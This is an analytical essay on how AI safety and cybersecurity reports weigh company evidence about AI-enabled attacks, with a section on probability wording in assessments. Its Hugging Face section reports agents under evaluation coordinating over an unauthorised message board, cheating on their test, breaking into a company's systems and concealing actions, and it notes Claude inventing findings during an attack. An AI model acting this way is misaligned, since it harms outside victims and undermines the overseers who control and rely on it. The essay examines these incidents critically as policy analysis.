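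The estimate also seems to leave out the hardest human work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the attack software and that this was the most difficult part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. That comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than the 80–90% estimate does, but Anthropic did not say how many people ran the campaign.

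Anthropic admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they saved. This admission is more credible than the headline figure because it does not make the product look good. Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publication, replacing "thousands of requests per second" with "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

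Security researchers complained mainly that Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can look for these traces in their own records to learn whether the same group attacked them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant who described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

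Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with the company. This gave some outsiders a way to check that the attacks took place. The attribution to China was harder to check because Anthropic's report did not explain how the company had reached that conclusion and, as SC Media noted at the time, no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it.

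The attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that defenders could already detect the techniques. Public indicators could therefore have helped a victim confirm the attack, but they would not have shown whether Claude or a person had carried out each step. To judge how much of the work AI did, outsiders would have needed the prompts, code samples and details of the failures that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US agency CISA, asked for.

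In the body of their February 2026 cyber section, Bengio and colleagues attributed the 80–90% figure to what "one AI developer reported". But in their key findings, they presented the partly autonomous attack as established fact, without mentioning that a developer was the source. They also applied the figure to "an intrusion", although Anthropic had estimated it for a campaign against about 30 targets, most of which the attackers failed to enter.

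The international reports made little use of the most informative part of Anthropic's disclosure, which was that Claude invented passwords during a real campaign. Their explanation of why AI was unreliable in long attacks relied on evidence from research settings, and the invented passwords would have supported it with evidence from an actual attack.

Like CERT-EU, CyberScoop apparently exaggerated the case. Its article opens with a claim that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which counts every organisation targeted as one breached.

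### The Mythos claims

In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities without human help. A single reported flaw is fairly easy to check, because the software's maker can reproduce it, but the total is much harder to check, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Totals can also mislead, as XBOW's count of submitted reports did.

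The main independent test was the AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The range did not measure how many unknown flaws the model could find in real software, so the result could not confirm Anthropic's total.

The rebuttals also addressed slightly different questions. AISLE argued that skilled experts can get comparable results from existing models, which may be true even if Mythos Preview was much better at working alone. VulnCheck based its doubts about AI-assisted discovery on a count of exploited flaws, so they concerned the effect on attacks rather than the model's ability to find flaws.

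European agencies acted before these disagreements were resolved. CERT-EU published its post on vulnerability discovery in April, and ENISA had an internal draft of its note by 4 May, at most five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Most of their advice was reasonable to give this early, because faster repairs and better protection of old systems would help even if Anthropic had exaggerated. ENISA's forecast about open-weight models was riskier, because it depends on how capable Mythos Preview is.

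NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that industry discussion focused on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when the Five Eyes agencies published their June statement. The agencies named neither model, so they at least avoided promoting a product.

Anthropic's next claims for Mythos Preview were easier to examine. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which the company published in July, described two attacks its researchers found with the model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

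A cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains why the HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret key. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checkable proof would help, but experts would still have to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

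### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised message board.

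About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They put much of their joint effort into cheating on the test OpenAI had set them, so the attack grew out of an evaluation rather than a criminal's plan.

Outsiders could examine this case better than the espionage campaign because the victim was a named company and the investigators could study what the agents had done instead of relying on OpenAI's account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, on the day the investigation came out, OpenAI acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

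The access still had limits. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the scope of the incident as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they had marked. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

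The break-in is strong evidence that AI agents can attack a real company's systems without a person directing them. Other developers' models also reached real systems during evaluations that summer.

The incident is weaker evidence of what criminals can do. The agents ran inside a leading AI company, and few criminals could match its models and computing power. The number of agents is a smaller obstacle, since the attacker in the reported PaperCut campaign had used hundreds. The incident also does not show that AI favours attackers, because it does not show how often defenders stop similar attempts.

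The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the break-in the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September, less than four weeks after the investigators' report. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that OpenAI's success in stopping the agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones.

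The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. The brief was mainly about whether people can direct and stop AI systems, and it did not assess whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

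In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle and neglected an established remedy, holding the company liable. The panel did recognise the lapses in basic security, but the objection has some force, because a body that learns about an incident mainly through the agents' behaviour may pay too little attention to managers' decisions. Wijk and colleagues had set out to understand the agents' behaviour, not to apportion blame within OpenAI.

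The brief is also not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, because Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind these methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

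OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards. They had also not disclosed whether the findings break any of those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The statement does not make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, each discovery would partly confirm the other, and it would be more likely that another laboratory could find them too.

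Withholding the details is easy to defend, because replacing a cryptographic standard across the internet takes years and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. But the lack of information also caused harm. Johnson describes speculation that widely used encryption was already broken and that banks might be vulnerable within days. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply as investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

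Part of the confusion came from a different discovery, a theoretical attack that Anthropic announced on 30 November. It targets newer standards, which governments are introducing because future quantum computers could break the old ones. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. When the companies wrote on 5 December that "these findings" do not affect the new US standards, they meant only the withheld findings. Anthropic's earlier paper does concern two of the newer algorithms, including ML-KEM. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has not announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM.

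Governments gave the withheld findings some support. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures by AI companies, called for speeding up the move to the new standards immediately. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. This confirmation is close to a replication if the NCSC's mathematicians worked through the argument themselves, but it adds much less if they relied on the American account.

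The reassuring statements were not independent of one another either. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and Caputo and colleagues describe the government's and companies' statements of 5 December as coordinated. The companies' own plans are more informative, because both brought forward the replacement of their cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they would be unlikely to rush such expensive work for publicity alone.

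Other organisations can follow the same advice without knowing the details, since they needed to move to the new standards anyway. But without those details, a bank with hundreds of systems cannot tell which ones use the weakened algorithms and should be moved first.

The announcement came too late for any of the international reports discussed so far to cover. To update their February remark about encryption, Bengio and colleagues would have to decide how much weight to give a result they may not be able to examine.

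### Using or excluding company evidence

The case for excluding company evidence is that outsiders often cannot reproduce it. A reviewer who accepts a company's figure also accepts its definitions and choice of examples. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for instance, AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations described, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But Anthropic chose which operations to describe and can see only those that use its own models. The report therefore cannot show that AI runs most cyberattacks, or even most AI-assisted ones. Repetition can also make company evidence look stronger than it is, as happened with KnowBe4's phishing figure.

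Leaving out all company evidence would also be a mistake. Without it, the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* would have lost its only example of a largely automated attack and its four sources on state-linked hackers, and would have described attackers as less advanced than they probably were. Reviewers would also miss the newest cases, such as one in Anthropic's September report of a Russian espionage group whose AI-assisted system automatically rebuilt and redeployed its hacking tools when security products detected them. Defenders would want to know about such a system long before anyone published an independent study of it.

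Excluding companies would not remove their influence, because governments also use their disclosures. The NSA's warning of 2 December, for example, was based partly on what AI companies had told the agency.

It is better to include company evidence and judge each part of a claim separately, because outsiders can often confirm that something happened even when they can't confirm the company's numbers.

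| Case | What people outside the company could examine | What still depends mainly on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Indicators, for organisations that received them privately | AI's share of the work and the attribution to China |
| Mythos Preview | The model's performance in UK tests | The total number of serious flaws it found unaided |
| Hugging Face break-in | The agents' behaviour, during six days at OpenAI | The period defined as the incident and the redactions |
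| Cryptographic weaknesses | The findings given to the US government, which briefed the NCSC | For the public, the methods, the affected algorithms and the severity |

By this standard, a reviewer could rely heavily on the Hugging Face investigation for the claim that AI agents can carry out a real attack unaided. The espionage report supports the narrower claim that attackers used AI for a large part of a real campaign, but it does not justify treating the 80–90% figure as a measurement.

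### Making company claims easier to check

AI companies could publish the indicators of an attack soon after they stop it, unless doing so would expose a victim or help the attacker. They could also describe attacks in a common vocabulary. Anthropic has since matched the 2025 espionage campaign to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and found 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Many attackers that Anthropic considered a medium risk had similar counts, but its own scoring method gave the campaign the maximum score of 100. Anthropic says this is because the catalogue does not yet cover an AI system's ability to decide what to do next and carry it out.

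The difference between the two results shows why companies would have to report not only a list of techniques but also how many people took part, how often they intervened and how many of the AI's actions failed. A review body could examine a sample of the records in confidence and publish only whether they support the company's figure. This would protect victims and avoid giving instructions to other attackers.

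**Access for outside investigators.** The Hugging Face investigation showed that a company can admit outsiders within weeks of an incident. METR wants such investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need deep access to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

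That order would suit international reports, which need reliable facts by their deadlines but can add explanations in a later edition. The UN panel also pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, though it doubted that existing practices would be enough for more capable agents.

The British tests of OpenAI's models answered questions that an investigation after an incident cannot, and other tests before release could do the same. Such tests need secure facilities, because a dangerous model could escape or be stolen. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations among its research priorities. Government access to models does not necessarily help everyone else. Hiscott and colleagues report, for example, that the White House announced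 a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it.

The most convincing check on a company's claim is for a second team to get the same result. To confirm a new flaw or a cryptographic attack, the team may need only the code or a proof. To test a model's hacking ability, it would need access to the model and a different test network. Nobody can rerun an espionage campaign, but other AI companies could search their own records for the same attackers.

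Anthropic and OpenAI could let a small group of mathematicians in several countries replicate the withheld cryptographic findings in confidence and then state publicly what they had verified. The companies could publish the methods once the most important systems no longer depend on the weakened algorithms. Until then, an international report could cite the group's verdict rather than ignore the findings or take the two companies at their word.

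## How the reports word uncertainty and agreement

Readers who cannot examine the evidence behind a judgement depend on its wording to tell how sure the writers were. Intelligence agencies call such wording estimative language. In its strict form, each term, such as "likely", stands for a stated range of probability.

A case from 1951 shows why agencies wanted fixed ranges. US analysts had to estimate whether the Soviet Union and its allies would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped to found the office that wrote such estimates, describes in *Words of Estimative Probability* how about twenty experts worked over the draft. The final text called an attack "a serious possibility", by which Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the text with him what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Any group that signs a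 joint assessment can agree on a phrase in this way while its members disagree about the probability.

### The probability scales

Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common scale for expressing uncertainty in the early 2000s, and the UK government now uses an updated version across its intelligence assessments. US practice changed after the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University notes used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the current rules in Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale.

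The table combines the ranges from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and the IPCC.

| Term | UK yardstick | US Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | 95–99% | Over 99% ("virtually certain") |
| Highly or very likely | 80–90% | 80–95% | Over 90% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 55–80% | Over 66% |
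| Near even | 40% to under 50% ("realistic possibility") | 45–55% ("roughly even chance") | 33–66% ("about as likely as not") |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20–45% | Under 33% |
| Highly or very unlikely | 10–20% | 5–20% | Under 10% |
| Remote | Over 0% to 5% | 1–5% | Under 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, so no term covers a chance of exactly 50%. The American ranges meet at their edges. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The IPCC can therefore call an event with a 95% chance "likely", but an analyst using the British scale should not.

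A word's meaning can also change over time. In an older Defence Intelligence scale, "unlikely" meant 15–20% (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015, *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*). It now means 25–35%, which doesn't overlap with the old range. Anyone comparing British forecasts from different years has to check which scale applied.

All three systems separate likelihood from confidence, which is how sound the basis for an estimate is. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but low confidence in a 50% estimate that a new criminal group will attack a bank. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The IPCC's confidence scale runs from very low to very high and combines the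 strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability". It also tells analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. An assessment of AI and cyberattacks could follow this advice by naming a measurement it lacks, such as the share of break-ins in which attackers used AI.

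### One forecast under each scale

Suppose an assessment states that AI will likely increase the number of attacks on European hospitals next year. "Likely" means a chance of about 55–75% under the UK yardstick, 55–80% under the US directive, and more than 66% under the IPCC scale. If the writers used no scale, readers can infer only that the writers probably thought the chance was above 50%.

The differences can affect a decision. For example, a hospital group might consider spending €60,000 on extra monitoring that would save €100,000 if attacks increased and nothing otherwise. The monitoring is worth buying if the chance of an increase is above 60%. The IPCC's "likely" would justify the purchase. The British and American ranges both include values above and below 60%, so the group would need a more precise estimate. If a report gave no scale, the decision would depend on what each manager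 took "likely" to mean.

Even with a precise probability, the forecast would not specify how much attacks would rise. A rise from 1,000 attacks to either 1,001 or 5,000 would fulfil it. For the forecast to be correct, AI must also have caused the rise, which a count of attacks cannot establish. A forecast that AI would "likely" cause at least 20% more successful break-ins, judged by a stated method, would be much more useful than one that only replaced "likely" with "65%".

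### The wording of the AI assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* does not appear to use a fixed probability scale. Its 2026 edition judged AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing, but gave no probability range for the phrase. More often, the report describes the state of the evidence, as when it found "strong evidence" that attackers were using AI.

These descriptions are closer to the IPCC's confidence ratings than to its probabilities. They suit a scientific review, whose main task is to explain what researchers know. But a reader cannot convert "strong evidence" that some attackers use AI into the probability that AI will cause more damage next year.

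In the 2025 *ENISA Threat Landscape*, Boutemeur and colleagues say they use words of estimative probability to separate ENISA's own assessments from what other sources reported. They refer readers to a matrix in the appendix, but none of the appendix's three headings mentions it, and the lexicon does not define "likely". The 2026 edition has a separate appendix on assessment methodology, which should be easier to find. British or American probability ranges for these words may differ from ENISA's, so ENISA's own ranges are a safer guide to either edition.

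The outlook in the 2025 edition also mixes hedged and unhedged forecasts. Boutemeur and colleagues write that cyber threats are "likely" to intensify through convergence, automation and industrialisation, and in the next sentence that AI "will" accelerate offensive innovation. If the second sentence explains the first, it should express the same uncertainty. If it is a separate forecast, they claim certainty about AI but not about the broader trend it is supposed to drive.

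Under ENISA's 2025 methodology, analysts score sources for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and rate each event's importance to the EU as high, medium or low. A "high" rating means the event may significantly affect Europe's resilience, not that it is probable or that its source is good. The executive summary gave no source score for the 80% phishing figure and qualified it only with the word "reportedly".

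CERT-EU, which follows its own published analytical standards, dropped a hedge when it summarised its report on 2025. In the report, it judged it "very likely" that AI would keep making deception easier to carry out on a large scale. In the post announcing the report, it presented this as a trend it anticipates, but wrote that such deception "will become significantly more scalable", without giving a probability.

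The Five Eyes statement says that frontier models "are anticipated" to transform attack and defence within months. That word is on neither the British nor the American scale, although both governments have published probability ranges that the signatories could have used. Choosing one country's scale might have been awkward. The six officials could instead have agreed on a percentage range and published that.

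A national agency can also use terms that are not on its own country's scale. The NCSC's assessment staff belong to the profession that maintains the UK yardstick, but the agency's December post used the phrase "possible – perhaps likely". If "possible" meant the yardstick's "realistic possibility", the phrase would cover probabilities of roughly 40–75%. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, intelligence analysts should explain any probability language that is not on the yardstick. The standards may not apply to a post written for network defenders, but most of its readers would not know that.

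Some practitioners doubt that fixed scales suit everyday work. A commentator in The Cipher Brief argues that US analysts seldom consult the directive's ranges, because much of the best analysis reaches officials in a quick email or phone call. The commentator calls it "quite unlikely" that analysts consult them and explains that this means less than 30%, which matches none of the directive's ranges. The objection is reasonable for a phone call, but much less so for an annual report that takes months to write and that thousands of strangers may read.

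### Five reasons for a hedge

A probability word tells readers how uncertain a writer is, but not why. The reason matters because different kinds of uncertainty need different remedies.

| Reason for the hedge | Phrase | Subject | What could remove the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | "reportedly China-linked" | CERT-EU on the group behind an AI-run intrusion | Technical evidence that others can check |
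| Conflicting evidence | "unclear" | The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on who gains more | Comparable measurements of attackers and defenders |
| Disagreement among authors | "possible – perhaps likely" | The NCSC on how many British networks are weak enough to break into | Each author's separate estimate |
| A forecast | "likely to persist" | ENISA on the threats it saw in 2025 | Time |
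| Diplomatic caution | "imputation" | ENISA on which group carried out an attack | A government willing to name the attacker |

The word "reportedly" shows that CERT-EU was relying on another source for the link to China, which more investigation could strengthen or disprove. The January 2025 report, by contrast, called it "unclear" whether attackers or defenders gain more, because there were plausible arguments on both sides. More examples of attackers using AI would not settle that question without similar evidence about defenders.

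Disagreement is the hardest reason to recognise from outside. The NCSC's phrase may be a compromise between colleagues who each preferred one of the two words, or one person's way of expressing a chance of about 50%. A joint text usually hides such differences because everyone has to accept the same sentence. ODNI tells US agencies to point out significant differences between them to their readers. A multinational report could do the same by printing the range of its contributors' estimates. An average would hide the disagreement, because ten people who all put the chance of an event at 60% have the same average as ten who split evenly between 30% and 90%.

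Forecasts carry some uncertainty however good the evidence is. ENISA wrote in September 2026 that "several of the dynamics" of the previous year were likely to persist. This is a safe forecast because it does not specify the dynamics or how many of them would have to end for it to be wrong.

ENISA defines "attribution" as a political determination, based on technical and intelligence evidence, that links an attack to an actor. It defines "imputation" as a provisional link based on technical indicators. Its analysts rely on national authorities for attribution and on trusted private companies for imputation. A report may therefore use the weaker word, "imputation", even when the technical evidence is strong, because no government has been willing to accuse another.

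One hedge can have several of these causes. "Reportedly China-linked" might reflect both second-hand evidence and an EU body's reluctance to accuse China on its own authority. Readers would learn more from an added clause, such as "according to the company that discovered the attack", than from a stronger or weaker probability word.

### How readers interpret the words

Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested whether people understand the IPCC's probability phrases as the panel intends. They used data from a large international survey in which people read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that each phrase was meant to express.

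Participants could consult the IPCC's table while they read, but only 27% of best estimates in the British sample and 25% in the Australian sample fell inside the official ranges. Depending on the phrase, the British sample had 162 to 177 people and the Australian sample had 198 to 217. Participants read the extreme phrases as much weaker than the IPCC intended.

The researchers then used answers from 331 to 352 Americans to build ranges that matched ordinary usage. In one version, "likely" meant 40–75% and "very likely" meant 75–100%. When they checked this version against the British and Australian answers, the share inside the ranges rose to 50% for the British and 45% for the Australians.

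Part of this improvement is almost automatic, because an answer is more likely to fall within a range of 75–100% than one of 90–100%. Half of the British answers still fell outside ranges designed to fit how people use the words, so some of the misunderstanding comes from differences between readers that no single set of ranges can remove.

Professionals may rank probability phrases in the same order but attach different numbers to them. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts to rate how well different percentages matched eight phrases. On average, both groups put the phrases in the order implied by the official American and British scales of the time, but those two scales gave different percentage ranges for every phrase.

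Where a report defines its probability words seems to affect how well readers understand them. In a study of 24 countries published in 2014, Budescu and other researchers found that people's interpretations were closer to the IPCC's intended meanings when the numerical range appeared directly after the word. For example, a writer can put "likely (55–75%)" instead of defining "likely" in an appendix. Some misunderstandings remained, but this is a simple improvement that ENISA and the NCSC could make to their next reports.

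These experiments used sentences about the climate and judgements by intelligence analysts. Company directors reading about AI may respond differently, particularly if they already have strong views on the technology. But they are unlikely to understand undefined words better than people who had a table of definitions.

### Arguments that reports understate or overstate danger

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and their co-authors argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They found that major assessments had underpredicted important changes more often than they had exaggerated them. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its main projections of sea-level rise because scientists did not yet agree on how to estimate them.

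They traced this partly to scientists' professional values. Researchers admire restraint and scepticism, so a scientist may lose more respect for a false alarm than for failing to predict a real disaster. Group drafting can strengthen the effect. If every contributor can object to an alarming sentence, the wording most likely to survive is whatever the most cautious contributor will accept.

There is also a good argument that security bodies make the opposite error, because missing an attack costs them more than raising a false alarm. Let M be the cost to an agency of failing to warn about a real threat, F the cost of a false alarm and p the probability of the threat. The agency should warn when

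p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an agency should warn whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. Most of its warnings about threats near that level will be false alarms. This is sensible as long as the agency gives the probability honestly. Officials exaggerate when, to make people act, they call a 10% risk "likely".

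The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons is a well-known security assessment that overstated a threat. Fear of missing another danger may have contributed, because the agencies had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 a year earlier. This one case does not show that agencies generally overstate threats. David Mandel, one of Ho's co-authors, and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian strategic intelligence analysts. They found that the forecasts were generally accurate and that the main error was too little certainty.

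Under ODNI's rules, analysts must not shape a judgement to support a policy, and they must not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

### How forecasts about AI and cyberattacks turned out

By December 2026 there were a few judgements about AI and cyberattacks that readers could compare with later events.

| Judgement | Wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | "almost certainly" | The two years have passed, but nobody has isolated AI's contribution |
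| ENISA, October 2025: hacktivist threats would continue | "highly likely" | Activists still carried out most attacks in ENISA's November 2026 report |
| ENISA, October 2025: threats would intensify through automation and industrialisation | "likely" | ENISA concluded in November 2026 that AI was industrialising attacks |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026: AI could not yet carry out attacks autonomously | "cannot yet" | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
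| AI Security Institute: its hardest test would last for some time | Expected it to last "a lot longer" | OpenAI's models solved it by mid-November 2026 |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: frontier models would exceed industry expectations | No probability given | Capabilities did so, but no matching rise in attacks was visible by late September |

ENISA's forecast about hacktivists was correct but easy to make, because activists already dominated its data. Its forecast about industrialisation was more ambitious, but the evidence that it came true is ENISA's own conclusion, reported by Euronews. To check this, an outside reviewer would need to know what ENISA meant by "industrialisation" in 2025 and how it measured the change.

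The clearest errors were underestimates of what AI could do. Consensus drafting is probably not the main cause, although the errors fit the argument of Brysse and her colleagues. The AI Security Institute, a national body, was also surprised, even though it did not have to negotiate its expectations with dozens of countries. The Five Eyes statement needed six signatures and was right about capabilities. The speed of AI progress explains these results better than how many people had to approve each text.

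None of these forecasts clearly overstated the danger, but this is weaker evidence against the second argument than it appears. Agencies are most likely to exaggerate the number of attacks and the harm they do, which incident data measure worst, so an agency can overstate these risks for years without being proved wrong. The NCSC gave its 2024 forecast a probability of at least 95% on its own yardstick, but nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

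The selection is also small and not random. A fair test would include every forecast from each body, with outcomes judged by people who had not written the forecasts. Even then, one failure would mean little. In its 2026 review, the NCSC rated three forecasts about attackers' use of AI "highly likely" (80–90%). If the three were independent, the chance of all three coming true would be only 51–73%. Testing whether the agency's "highly likely" events happen 80–90% of the time would take dozens of such forecasts, each with a date and a measurable outcome.
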